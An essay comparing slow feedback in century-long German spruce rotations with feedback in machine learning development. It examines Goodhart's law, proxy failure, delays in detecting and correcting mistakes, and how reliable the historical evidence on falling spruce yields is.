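# Slow feedback in century-long forest rotations, and whether machine learning escapes it

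## Why would slow-growing forests be a poor comparison for machine learning?

Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry, the management of woodland by measurement and calculation, between about 1765 and 1800. Over the following century, German foresters used it to replace mixed, mostly broadleaf woods with stands of a single conifer, usually Norway spruce. By the usual account, the first crop grew very well and the second grew worse, but nobody could be sure of this for a hundred years. Critics of artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a warning. Machine learning systems are programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data, and their developers, like the foresters, rely on measurements that capture only part of what people want.

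A spruce takes eighty years or more to reach felling size, while a machine learning system takes hours to months to train. If someone chooses the wrong metric to guide the work, the mistake should come to light at least hundreds of times sooner in machine learning.

### The forest as an account book

The version of the story that writers on AI usually cite comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about how states simplify the things they govern. In Scott's telling, eighteenth-century rulers cared about their forests mainly as a source of revenue, and late in the century their officials began to fear a shortage of wood. Under the method already in use, foresters divided a forest into as many plots as there were years in the growth cycle and cut one plot a year, assuming that every plot would yield the same amount. This assumption was wrong because the maps were bad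 and large trees were unevenly spread.

Better measurement came first. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and the number of each colour left over showed how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standardized tree, the *Normalbaum*, for each size class, and checked the result against real trunks. From this they built yield tables of the timber to expect from trees of a given size and age under normal conditions. With the tables and a few field checks, a forester could estimate the wood in a whole forest and the income from it.

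For Scott, the decisive step came next, when foresters began to make the forest resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted large tracts at once in straight rows, so the trees in each stand were the same age. Spruce was first planted to restore overused woods. The profits from the first rotation (the time from planting a stand to felling it, roughly 80 to 120 years for Central European spruce) were so large that few owners went back to mixed planting. Scott calls the success "a rather long short run", because a single rotation might take eighty years.

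Then the second generation of pure spruce produced less timber, with a forester quoted in the book putting the loss at 20 to 30 percent. Scott's explanation is that the first crop had drawn on fertility that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil. He tells the story as a parable about bureaucratic power and relies on foresters' writings for the biology, so his book is better evidence of how the story is told than of how much timber was lost.

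Retellings of his account tend to omit two relevant details. First, peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines as soon as the mixed woods were gone, not a century later, but the tables left out those losses. Second, the uniform forest was a good place for experiments. With species and age held constant, foresters could study fertilizer, rainfall and weeding far more easily than in the old woods, so they had comparatively quick tests of the variables they had thought to vary.

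### Proxies, targets and how they come apart

Suppose a school board wants children to learn. It can't observe learning directly, so it sets a standardized test and rewards schools whose scores rise. Learning is the target, what the board ultimately wants, and the test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in used to guide decisions. At first, better teaching may be the main way to raise scores. Then teachers discover that drilling the kind of question on the test works faster, and scores keep rising while learning stalls or declines. This divergence between proxy and target is called proxy failure.

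The pattern is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) collected cases from government, ecology, neuroscience and AI, and argued that they share a mechanism. Pressure arises when rewards or selection depend on a proxy for some target, and the system is complicated enough that some ways of raising the proxy do nothing for the target. People or processes then drift towards whatever raises the proxy most easily, even if nobody cheats. This pressure can be resisted, and John, Caldwell and colleagues use the term for partial divergence between proxy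 and target as well as collapse.

Spruce fits this fairly well, on the foresters' own terms. Scott quotes their aim as the "greatest possible constant volume of wood", so they wanted a yield that would last, but they could measure and reward only the yield of the present crop. Drawing down the soil raised that yield without helping the lasting one. Foresters also cleared away leaf litter and dead wood, which supported lasting yield but added nothing to the tables.

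The link between proxy and target can break in several ways, and they differ in how long the break takes to show. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- *Regressional.* Write the proxy as M = G + e, where G is the target and e is random error. Whoever picks the option with the highest M also picks a lucky error. If G and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy will on average sit only 5 points above average on the target.
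- *Extremal.* Hard selection pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the old relation between M and G no longer holds.
- *Causal.* The intervention itself changes the relation. A planner who builds a great many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind.
- *Adversarial.* Other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy.

An error due to chance shows up as soon as someone measures again. The error with spruce seems to have been mostly of the causal kind. Foresters used the yields of a first crop, grown on soil that mixed woods had made, to predict later yields, but planting spruce changed the soil. Measuring the trees more often could not have revealed the error before the soil changed.

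### How a model gets from a measured signal to its users

A machine learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a question or a photograph into an output. To train it, developers choose a signal that a computer can calculate for every attempt, such as the distance between a prediction and the recorded answer, or the score that a human rater gave a reply. This signal is a proxy for what the developers want, from the first step of training. An algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in whichever direction improves the signal. The developers then evaluate the model on tasks they kept out of the training data, often using quite different measures, and compare it with earlier versions. If the results disappoint them, they change the signal or the data and train again. Otherwise, they deploy the model, releasing it to real users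 for real tasks. Training can take hours for a small model and months for a very large one, and developers can evaluate saved copies while it is still running.

### Three delays

Three delays separate a bad choice from its repair. The onset delay lasts from the action until the harm begins. The detection delay lasts from then until someone notices the harm and traces it to its cause. The correction delay lasts from then until the practice has changed.

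Scott does not divide the spruce story into onset, detection and correction delays, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If foresters plant a stand in 1800 and fell it in 1880, the harm to timber begins with the second crop, so the onset delay is about one rotation, or 80 years. The second crop then has to grow for a decade or two before its weakness stands out, which agrees with the "about one century" in the passage Scott quotes. That makes the detection delay about 20 years, or longer if it includes the time needed to agree on the cause, which was complicated. The correction delay is the hardest to estimate. The first remedies Scott describes were nest boxes for birds, ant colonies and reintroduced spiders, all in forests that foresters still planted with one conifer. Even a fully convinced forester who replaces each stand only when it is due for felling needs another 80 years to get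 through the whole forest. The three delays add up to roughly 180 years.

How the total delay divides between onset and detection depends on what counts as the harm. If soil depletion counts, and not just the poor second crop, the harm begins well inside the first rotation and the detection delay is correspondingly longer. The total is the same, but more of it could be shortened, because a better soil test might have cut decades from the detection delay but could not have revealed a harm that did not yet exist.

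### The argument from speed

The case for setting the forestry comparison aside can now go into steps.

1. People correct a proxy failure once they see it and know its cause.
2. Foresters saw theirs only after about a century, because a whole rotation had to pass first.
3. Developers of machine learning see theirs within hours to months, because a cycle of training and evaluation takes no longer than that.
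4. The harm that a proxy failure does depends mostly on how long it runs before someone corrects it.
5. So the forestry story overstates the danger for AI.

The argument in this section is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published it with forestry as the comparison, though several authors come close. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, uses Scott's forest as a warning about AI and calls the parallels "not merely superficial". Those she lists include favoring short-term optimization over long-term sustainability, a narrow range of cultural viewpoints, and the urge to quantify. She notes that the damage to the forest became visible only after several generations, but she doesn't list the pace of feedback as a parallel, and that is where the two cases differ most.

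*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) comes closest to making this argument. It compares machine learning with the bureaucracies that Scott described and names feedback as one key difference. A bureaucrat's categories stayed fixed until somebody forced a change, whereas an algorithm's categories are "self-correcting" because the system updates them as people react. Each film a viewer picks on Netflix, for example, changes the group in which the service places that viewer. This resembles premise 3, but the system only adjusts its categories to do better on its objective, such as keeping people watching, and cannot detect that the objective was a poor choice. Farrell and Fourcade are also wary of these feedback loops, arguing that they are harder for the public to see and contest than the old ones were.

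All four premises can be tested against evidence, and the one readers will accept most readily, that people correct the failures they see, is less certain than it looks. Farrell and Fourcade remark that the public did notice the failures of the bureaucracies Scott describes, but officials largely ignored what the public thought. The peasants were in much the same position. Correction can also go wrong. John and colleagues recount that French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid a bounty for dead rats, then switched to paying for tails because the corpses piled up and became a nuisance. Rats without tails were soon running about the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the money. The failure was plain to see, but when the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

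The century in premise 2 is a historical claim, which yield and soil records can support or undermine. Premise 3 depends on whether the quick tests measure the right thing, and there is a general reason to doubt that they do. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics* that people have limited time to construct a proxy, so it cannot include information about long-run outcomes. A journal, for example, has to decide whether to accept a study before knowing whether it will replicate. If a proxy leaves out the slow part of a target, fast feedback is mostly feedback about the proxy. A commenter on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* similarly argues that it is very hard to train a system by trial and error on real tasks whose results take a long time to arrive, so developers will probably train on tasks with quick results and count on the skill to transfer.

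Te Pūnaha Matatini (2025), a New Zealand research centre, works through an example in which the quick measurement and the slow outcome diverge. An AI-controlled trap is meant to kill rats and spare weka, a flightless native bird. As the system gets better at recognizing rats, the rats decline and the weka recover. If accuracy improves further, both species die out, because the traps catch more weka by mistake as the birds multiply. A test of the recognition software alone would have shown steady progress.

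Harm may depend on more than how long a failure goes uncorrected. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and they single out AI for that reason. On this view, the speed that reveals a failure sooner also helps cause it, since a training run can try more ways of raising a number in a week than a forestry service could in a century. Exposure, meaning how much land or how many people a practice has reached by the time it is corrected, depends on the rate of spread as well as on the delay. Foresters had to replant one stand at a time, whereas a company can release a new model to all its users on the same day.

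## Did the costs of spruce monoculture really take a century to appear?

The claim that German foresters saw their mistake only after about a century and the figure of a 20 to 30 percent loss both come from a single paragraph by the forester Richard Plochmann, which Scott reproduces in *Seeing Like a State*. Plochmann equated the loss with a drop of "one or two site classes" over two or three generations of pure spruce, and he called that drop a well-known and frequently observed fact.

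A site class is a forester's grade for how well trees grow on a piece of ground. Foresters assign it by measuring the trees' height, determining their age and looking up both in a yield table. This works as well at thirty years as at ninety, so they can see a drop in class decades before felling.

*An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969) records that Plochmann earned a forestry degree from Munich, spent six years on the university's staff, ran a forest district on the edge of the Alps for several years, and then held Munich's chair of forest policy and forest history. The paragraph comes from lectures he gave at Corvallis, which Oregon State University published as *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page booklet on the whole country with two pages of references. In the part that Scott quotes, Plochmann names no study, no region and no number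 of stands. He was telling American colleagues what German foresters took for granted. The paragraph is therefore good evidence of what the profession believed in the 1960s, but weak evidence of how much wood the second crop lost.

The century may be a round figure too. Plochmann told Maunder and Mason that German spruce and pine stood for about 100 years on average. He also said that foresters had needed about a hundred years to find out which seed of Douglas fir, an American tree, suited German conditions. From a man who worked with hundred-year crops, "about one century" may mean little more than "not before the next crop". (Scott's word for the worst cases, *Waldsterben* or forest death, belongs to the 1980s, when Germans used it for damage they blamed on air pollution.)

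### Wiedemann's Saxon stands

The first serious evidence of falling yields came from Germany in the 1920s, according to *Evidence of productivity changes*, part of a review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Its source is a study that Eilhard Wiedemann published at Tharandt, near Dresden, in 1923. The title translates roughly as "Falling increment and stagnating growth of spruce in the middle and lower altitudes of the Saxon state forests". Increment is the wood that a stand adds in a year.

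Wiedemann's stands grew on the lower and middle ground of Saxony. The altitude matters because spruce in Central Europe is naturally mostly a mountain tree. The forester Julian Evans's 1997 article *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* gives the German title correctly in its bibliography, but its text puts the stands in "lower Saxony". Lower Saxony is a different part of Germany, well to the north-west.

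Wiedemann reported that second- and third-rotation spruce was growing poorly over significant areas and looked unhealthy. Evans (2000) reports in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* that the later crops had dropped two site classes in 8 percent of plantations.

To compare this with Plochmann's general loss, suppose that both men used classes of similar width and that a fall of two classes reduces the timber by 30 percent. If the other 92 percent of plantations lost nothing, the forest as a whole lost 0.08 × 30, or 2.4 percent. If they all dropped one class and lost 20 percent, the total loss was about 21 percent. The 8 percent figure is consistent with both cases, because it counts only the stands that fell furthest. Readers who know the story from Scott will probably picture the higher loss, but later reviewers describe something much nearer the lower one.

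Researchers proposed several causes for the Saxon decline. Evans lists needle-eating insects, air pollution, monoculture itself, and intensive forestry in general. He thinks much of the decline came from planting spruce on unsuitable ground.

In *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (1999), Robert Powers of the US Forest Service drew on German and Danish investigations from 1939 and 1961 to explain what foresters called "spruce sickness". It struck poorly drained lowland with heavy clay soil, where the old broadleaf trees had left root channels. After the conversion to spruce, these channels gradually plugged and the soil drained badly. Standing water in the wet season kept the spruce roots close to the surface, where they dried out in a drought. On better-drained land, the sickness either did not occur or occurred only where earlier use had already degraded the soil.

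Scott instead attributes the decline to the first crop using up stored fertility. If that were the whole cause, second crops should have declined on most kinds of soil. By Powers's account, the decline was mostly limited to wet clay, as expected if blocked drainage was the cause. Another difficulty for Scott's explanation is that the overused woods foresters first planted with spruce had less stored fertility for a first crop to use up.

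Powers concludes that foresters had planted the wrong tree in the wrong place. That answers the general charge that conifers ruin soil, but foresters would still have discovered the mistake late. On the clay, the first spruce crop started growing while the old channels were still open, so a forester who judged the site by that crop would have called it suitable. The site became unsuitable as the channels filled. Unless they dug up roots to check their depth, foresters could learn this only from the second crop.

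### How far the decline reached

According to FAO, later investigations have not confirmed an extensive problem in Europe, and forests there now generally grow faster than they did fifty years ago. Evans gives the details. In Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia, young stands of pure spruce were more vigorous in the 1990s than equivalent stands 50 or 100 years earlier. Danish researchers found no great change between first and second rotations of Norway spruce, and Swedish researchers found that the second rotation grew better. In the Netherlands, second-rotation forest generally grew 30 percent faster than the first, and in Britain most second crops equalled or beat their predecessors.

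Powers similarly concluded from Earl Stone's 1975 review of the European research that the reported declines were often "more mythical than real". Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation generally grew more than the first. Where growth did fall, Stone could trace it to soil differences that predated the plantation, a period of farming between tree crops, or the long-standing custom of gathering litter from the forest floor.

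The four reviews provide less independent support than their number suggests. Evans wrote all three of the texts that discuss Saxony here, including the FAO one, so they amount to a single reading of the evidence. Powers wrote separately but relied on some of the same studies, including Evans's own. Both also thought plantations necessary, and Powers calls them "the world's best hope" for meeting the demand for wood. They may still be right about Saxony, because measurements of young stands there are hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

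Evans also argues partly from an absence of studies. He points out in FAO's review that researchers have mostly compared rotations where somebody was already worried about yields, so the older literature probably exaggerates the problem. The lack of any such study for vast plantations suggests to him that their managers are not seeing obvious declines. But he also says that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next, often lose the exact location of their plots and sometimes change how they measure. Managers without records will notice a stand that fails, but not one that yields a tenth less than the previous stand did before they were born. The lack of studies is therefore evidence against a widespread collapse, but only weak evidence against a modest loss.

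### The same comparison in faster forests

Trees that grow quickly let foresters compare successive crops within one career. Evans and Powers report the following cases, with Saxony included for comparison.

| Trees and place | Rotation | Second crop against the first | Later crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway spruce, Saxony | roughly 80 to 120 years | in 8% of plantations, second or third crops two site classes lower | young stands in the 1990s more vigorous than those of 50 or 100 years before |
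| Radiata pine, South Australia | about 35 years | about 30% lower | better than the first, after foresters changed their methods |
| *Pinus patula*, Swaziland | 15 to 17 years | little difference on 86% of the forest, lower on 13% | third crop 6 to 11% above the second on the main soils |
| Chinese fir, southern China | short, for small poles | about 10% lower; 26% less volume in another study | up to a further 40% lower |
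| Loblolly and slash pine, a Louisiana trial | 22 years | 56% and 38% less wood at age ten | no data |

The closest match to the spruce case is in South Australia, where foresters began planting radiata pine around 1920 on scrubland that had produced no timber. They felled the oldest stands by the 1950s and replanted. In 1966 Andrew Keeves compared yield-class maps of the first and second crops in two forest reserves. Powers reports that the best class had nearly vanished and that most of the mapped areas had dropped by at least one class, which meant 30 to 60 percent less growth a year. People feared that pine was somehow poisoning the soil.

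Crews had caused the decline by burning the branches and needles left after felling. On those sandy soils, this left the next crop with less moisture and nitrogen and more weeds competing for both. Experiments in the 1980s showed that leaving the debris in place would probably remove the decline, and by 1990 others had similar results with weed control and nitrogen fertilizer. Evans reports that once foresters had changed their methods and planted better stock, the second and third crops grew substantially better than the first. A second crop can lose a third of its yield, but South Australia is a poor argument against growing a single species, because foresters reversed the loss while still growing pine.

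The Australian reports prompted Evans to start measuring pine in Swaziland's Usutu Forest in 1968. The trial was a severe test, because nobody thinned or fertilized his plots and the company that ran the forest clear-felled large areas at a time. In his 1997 article, Evans compared three crops. Yields did not decline on soils from granite and gneiss, which cover 86 percent of the forest. There the second crop had 284 cubic metres of wood per hectare at age 14 and the third had 302. Yields did decline on about an eighth of the forest, where the soils come from gabbro, a slow-weathering rock that leaves little phosphate. They fell roughly 18 percent, from about 301 cubic metres in the first crop to 248 in the second, then showed no significant change in the third, at 255. Evans warns, though, that the first-crop figures are unreliable and probably a little high.

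In Swaziland, Evans's early observations in 1975 suggested that second crops were doing worse in general. But according to Powers, when Evans compared more than 100 matched plots three years later, he found few statistically significant declines.

The worst figures are for Chinese fir, which covers about 6 million hectares of subtropical China. People there harvest whole trees for small poles and often take the foliage, bark and sometimes roots as well. If a stand lost 10 percent of its yield in the second crop and a further 40 percent in the third, the third crop would yield 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6) of the first. Evans quotes Chinese researchers who blame the burning of debris, and the erosion and nutrient loss that follow, rather than the fir itself. Good measurements are scarce, so nobody knows how much of the 6 million hectares has declined this far.

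The Louisiana trial is small, but it is the closest match to Scott's version of the spruce story. Before planting, crews burned the site, and on some plots they also broke up the soil with discs, or broke it up and heaped it into raised beds. The mechanical work increased the yield of the first crop. After 22 years foresters felled the trees, burned the debris and replanted the same species without the mechanical work. Ten years later the new trees had far less wood than the first ones had at that age. Some of that gap may come from skipping the preparation. But about 34 years after the original work, the disced plots had a continuous layer of soil 20 to 25 centimetres down that was hard enough to hinder roots. Powers concludes that the treatment "apparently suppressed" the second crop. The practice that improved the first harvest thus seems to have damaged the second, and researchers could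 see the decline after 32 years.

### Why Saxony is hard to settle

Differences between a spruce crop planted in 1820 and its successor planted in 1910 also reflect everything else that changed in those ninety years. Some of those other changes look like damage from monoculture, and others hide it.

Litter raking is the most awkward factor, because it can make spruce look either more or less harmful than it was. For generations villagers raked needles and leaves out of the woods, mainly as bedding for their animals, and so removed nutrients that would have returned to the soil. Where they raked under the first spruce crop, the second began on poorer ground, and an observer who knew only the species would blame the spruce. When the raking stopped, growth recovered, and the same observer would conclude that spruce did no harm. Earlier farming can also mislead, because trees may grow badly on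 land that was once ploughed or grazed, whatever harm the species itself does.

Weather can bias a comparison between successive crops in either direction. In Swaziland, a severe drought between 1989 and 1992 hit the third crop, which Evans thinks would otherwise have outgrown the second by more. In Saxony, a run of dry summers would have done the most harm to shallow-rooted spruce on clay, so some of what looked like soil exhaustion may have been the effect of drought.

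Nitrogen from polluted air helps the trees grow. Evans's 1997 article, discussing a famous English wheat experiment, estimates that up to 30 kilograms per hectare arrive each year, mainly in rain. Harvesting removed about 40 kilograms a year from a pine plantation in Tanzania. The places differ, but the amounts are close enough that pollution could replace much of the nitrogen lost through felling. European researchers also credit rising carbon dioxide and better planting stock for today's faster growth.

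With such trends, forests could suffer the loss Plochmann described and still grow faster than earlier generations. According to FAO's review, the best average yearly growth of Sitka spruce in Britain rose by 1 cubic metre per hectare with each successive decade of planting. Plochmann's loss would reduce the growth of a Norway spruce stand from 10 cubic metres per hectare a year to 7 or 8, and a trend as strong as the British one would make that up in twenty or thirty years.

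Faster growth now than fifty years ago therefore does not quite refute Plochmann's claim. Testing it would require comparing today's spruce with the trees that would be growing on the same ground, in the same air, if the first conversion had never happened, and that forest does not exist. Powers distinguishes current productivity, which is what a stand actually grows, from potential productivity, which is the most that soil and climate allow. Weeding, denser planting and better seedlings bring a stand closer to its potential, whereas compaction or lost organic matter lowers the potential itself. If the first crop grew far below its potential, the second can outgrow it even on worse soil.

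Measuring the soil directly often doesn't solve this problem. Evans complains that sound baseline data are rare, that many soil values vary widely within a single year, and that comparisons based on one pair of plots "can be wildly unreliable". Even Powers, who is confident that obvious declines are rare and come from poor soil management, expects the controversy to continue until someone conclusively demonstrates sustained productivity.

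### What can be said about the timing

Storms and insects can ruin a stand at any age, so some of their damage, like the peasants' losses, came before a second crop. *Seeing Like a State* treats both as hazards of planting one species at one age, because a storm or insect that can destroy one tree can destroy them all. Plochmann told Maunder and Mason that the storms of February and March 1967 felled around 30 million cubic metres of timber in central Europe and cut German prices by nearly half, but he did not say how much of that timber was pure spruce. Evans attributes many insect outbreaks to how people manage plantations, such as leaving stumps and debris where insects breed, which weakens the link between pests and monoculture.

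The loss of yield could not appear until the second crop. In South Australia, planting began around 1920, the second crop went in by the 1950s, foresters saw the decline in the early 1960s, and they had largely corrected it by 1990. The onset delay was therefore about 35 years, the detection delay about 10 and the correction delay nearly 30. The onset delay is one rotation, which for spruce is most of a century, so Plochmann's "about one century" is roughly right for ground where the second crop did decline. It does not describe German spruce forests as a whole, most of which may have had no large loss of yield.

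Wiedemann's date of 1923 fits this well. Powers places the great conversion to spruce early in the nineteenth century. If foresters planted a stand in 1820 and felled it at ninety years, the second crop was thirteen years old in 1923, barely old enough to grade. For stands like that, Wiedemann could hardly have reported the costs much earlier, and almost the whole century was onset delay.

Wiedemann's third-rotation stands suggest that foresters on the oldest plantations could have recognized a failing second crop some fifty years before he did. If a third crop was ten years old when he published, rotations of 80 years would put the first planting in 1753, before scientific forestry had properly begun. Rotations of 60 years would put it in 1793, which is more plausible, and the second planting in 1853. The second crop's weakness should then have been visible by about 1873. For the belief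 that conifers degrade the soil, Powers cites, among others, an 1868 work by a writer named Grigor, but does not say what evidence Grigor had.

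## How did the delay keep foresters from correcting course?

Foresters could have seen the weakness of the second spruce crop on the oldest plantations by about 1873, but Wiedemann did not report the decline until 1923. Part of the delay came from the long rotation, because foresters could not see how a second crop would grow until they had felled the first. The rest came from what foresters measured, what they earned, and their practice of converting forests one stand at a time.

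### A reserve that hides the loss

If the first spruce crop drew on fertility left by the old mixed forest, as Scott believed, its good yield was not evidence that the method would keep working.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a spruce crop needs 60 units of a nutrient over its lifetime. Rain and weathering rock supply 30 units in that time, and the old forest left 45 in the soil. The first crop takes 60 of the 75 available units and grows in full. The second has the remaining 15 units plus 30 new ones, three quarters of what it needs. The third has only the 30 supplied during its own lifetime. If the old forest had left 450 units, the first crop would have grown no better, but the shortage would not have appeared until the sixteenth crop. A full first harvest therefore shows only that the reserve held at least 30 units. Foresters could have learned its size only by measuring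 the soil.

In this example the nutrients leave the site with the timber. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann instead wrote that the nutrient cycle "was nearly stopped", which suggests that nutrients stayed on the site in a form that roots could not use. The introduction to *Greater accumulation of litter in spruce (Picea abies) compared to beech* gives the explanation from the older German literature. Spruce needles are tough and chemically well protected, so they decay slowly and build up a layer of humus that holds nutrients. The topsoil turns more acid, and the larger soil animals become less active. Beech litter is supposed to decay faster. Beech roots also draw nutrients up from deeper soil and leave channels that spruce roots can follow, which fits Powers's account of the clay soils in Saxony.

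Soil studies support parts of this explanation. *The spatial distribution of potentially toxic elements in the mountain forest topsoils* reports a humus layer 4 to 9 centimetres thick in the Silesian Beskids, mountains in southern Poland where foresters replaced mostly beech woods with spruce, and attributes the layer's growth to the change of species. But according to the full title of the litter study, the build-up under spruce "is not a consequence of the inherent recalcitrance of needles". The needles are not especially hard to break down, so the cause must lie in the conditions where they fall.

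The effect on acidity depends on the soil. *Does mixing of beech (Fagus sylvatica) and spruce (Picea abies) litter hasten* compares two Austrian sites. On the richer soil, the top ten centimetres had a pH of 3.5 under spruce, 3.7 under a mixture of the two trees and 4.0 under beech. A lower pH is more acidic, and a drop of half a point means roughly three times the acidity. On the poorer soil, the figures were 3.3, 3.1 and 3.1, so the soil under spruce was slightly less acidic than the others. The researchers could not test the differences at either site statistically.

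Air pollution also makes it hard to trace the cause of acid soil. In the Ore Mountains, on the Saxon-Czech border, 100 to 200 kilograms of sulphur per hectare reached the ground under mature spruce each year in the late 1970s, according to *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains* (Novotný, Fadrhonsová and Šrámek, 2024). After foresters felled the damaged stand, the amount dropped to about what landed on open ground. The spruce crowns had evidently been catching pollution from the air, so a soil sample from under them reflected both the choice of tree and the smoke.

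At least one second crop has done very well. The spruce at Höglwald in Bavaria, the second generation after hardwood, has outgrown the top height class of the standard yield table, according to *Changes in emission regime for nitrogen and sulfur in Germany*. Some lost growth was also easy to restore. Laatsch, a professor who described Bavarian forests to an Irish audience in 1961, reported that a single dose of nitrogen had doubled the yearly growth of poor pine woods for several years, lifting them from the fourth of Bavaria's five quality classes to the first. These were pines on nitrogen-poor ground, and the benefit may not have lasted, but the result shows that a low grade didn't have to mean permanent damage.

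Soil science therefore supports a limited version of Scott's account. Spruce can change the soil in ways that the first crop's yield does not show, but the amount of change and its effect on the next crop vary with the site.

### Half a trial in a career

Farm researchers can test a new variety of sunflower or potato in about 100 days, but learning how much a forest yields over one rotation takes about 100 years in temperate climates (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2018, *Maintenance of long-term experiments for unique insights into forest growth dynamics*). Only two 80-year rotations fit between 1765, when scientific forestry began, and 1925, shortly after Wiedemann's report. A forester who worked for 40 years saw half a rotation, while a plant breeder with one harvest a year could see 40 harvests in the same time.

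Planting more stands did not solve this problem. A forest with one plot for each year of an 80-year rotation provides a harvest to measure every year, so a forestry office always had data. But foresters could not plant a second spruce crop until 80 years after the conversion began, or fell it at maturity until year 160. Until then, even thousands of plots would only have made the estimate of the first crop more precise.

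A shorter rotation brings the second crop forward, and Scott says the new forests did shorten the time from planting to felling. But shorter rotations may also have made the problem worse. *Socio-ecological implications of modifying rotation lengths in forestry*, a review of Nordic forestry, predicts that they will generally be bad for soil nutrients.

Long rotations also made foresters cautious. Plochmann told his interviewers, Maunder and David Mason, that one mistake in a hundred years might ruin the result, so a forester had to be conservative. Mason added that a maker of washing machines can try one thing after another and switch when something works better, but a forester can't. This caution should have slowed the spread of spruce monoculture, but once spruce was normal practice, the cautious choice was probably to keep planting it.

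Caution could also make an experiment less informative, as Plochmann's account of Douglas fir shows. Foresters feared that an unknown disease or insect might wipe out the American tree twenty to forty years after planting, so they planted it in small groups within stands of beech, spruce or pine, which would survive its loss. The Douglas firs grew much faster than their neighbours and soon stood above them "like little towers or chimneys", and storms blew them down. Plochmann concluded that the approach had been completely wrong, because on the American coast the tree forms large pure stands after fires. Foresters could not learn from the small groups how a pure stand would grow.

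### Why early results favoured spruce

Critics objected to monoculture well before the first crop was due for felling. *Diversity and Productivity in Forests* (Pretzsch, 2005) traces the dispute. In 1804 Georg Ludwig Hartig, often called the father of forestry science, recommended that foresters turn all mixtures of conifers and broadleaf trees into pure stands as soon as circumstances allowed. In 1828 Heinrich Cotta called the drive for pure stands everywhere "an old and highly detrimental prejudice". He argued that mixed stands grow better, suffer less from storms and insects, and provide more kinds of timber. Karl Gayer likewise argued in 1886 that mixed forest produced more timber and more valuable timber.

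The first rotation had been profitable, which weighed against these arguments, and according to *Seeing Like a State* it had also ended the decline in the domestic wood supply. The uniform forest was easier to run, since crews with little experience could follow a few standard rules. It also became the accepted standard of good management. Inspectors looked for straight rows and clear ground, and a forest guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble.

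Early measurements also favoured spruce. From about 1870, German states founded forest research stations, which set up plots to compare pure and mixed stands. The early results, published from 1912 on, showed that on many sites pure spruce or Douglas fir produced far more than any mixture. Pretzsch's comparison of yield tables for the main commercial trees shows that these two conifers had produced two to four times as much dry wood as the others at 50 years. At 100 years they still led, but beech and silver fir had caught up considerably.

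The critics' most testable claim, that mixed forest grows more wood, turned out to be wrong in many places. Wiedemann, who had described the failing spruce in Saxony, later answered the enthusiasts for mixed forest by asking for "hard facts next to emotions". But foresters could not easily test the warnings about storms and insects on plots set up to measure growth, because a storm may not strike a given plot for decades.

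Even a forester who accepted Plochmann's estimate of the loss had little reason to change if he cared only about wood. In an example from Pretzsch, pure spruce yields 800 tonnes of dry wood per hectare and pure beech 480. If the two trees neither help nor hinder each other, an equal mixture yields 640 tonnes, 20 percent less than pure spruce. If every pure spruce crop after the first yields 25 percent less, the middle of Plochmann's range, each later crop yields 600 tonnes. After two rotations, pure spruce has produced 1,400 tonnes and the mixture 1,280. The mixture catches up only at the end of the fifth rotation, at least four centuries after planting. If later spruce crops yield 30 percent less, the mixture catches up after the third rotation, and if they yield 20 percent less, it never does.

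The calculation leaves out storms, insects, prices and any further decline in later crops, and its result would be much worse for spruce on Saxony's wet clay. But it helps explain why a second-crop loss of the size Plochmann described didn't end the argument.

Pretzsch reports a widespread belief that a forest managed for sustainable timber would automatically fulfil all its other functions. Anyone who held this belief would see no need to check the functions that foresters' tables left out. Otto von Hagen drew attention to the forest's protective and recreational roles in 1867, but they did not enter the planning rules.

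### How much forest a mistake reaches

The slow growth of trees might seem to limit the damage from a bad method, since foresters could change only a small part of the forest each year. A calculation suggests otherwise. If foresters convert new land at a steady rate until they have corrected the practice, then

exposure = yearly rate of conversion × (onset delay + detection delay + correction delay),

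up to the size of the whole forest.

In a hypothetical forest of 100,000 hectares on a 100-year rotation, foresters fell 1,000 hectares each year and replant them with spruce. The second crop begins in year 100. If foresters can measure its decline 30 years after replanting, the evidence arrives in year 130. Returning to mixed woods at the same pace takes them another century. The formula gives 1,000 × (100 + 30 + 100), or 230,000 hectares, more than twice the size of the forest. Exposure is limited to the forest's area, so it is all 100,000 hectares.

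| Year | Mixed woods (ha) | First spruce crop (ha) | Second spruce crop (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 130, decline measured | 0 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 70,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 230 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Foresters who replace each stand when it reaches harvest age take exactly one rotation to convert the whole forest. If the harm appears only in the second crop, the first stands that could show it are also planted one rotation after the conversion starts. The foresters therefore finish converting the forest just as those stands begin to grow, whether the rotation is 50 years or 150.

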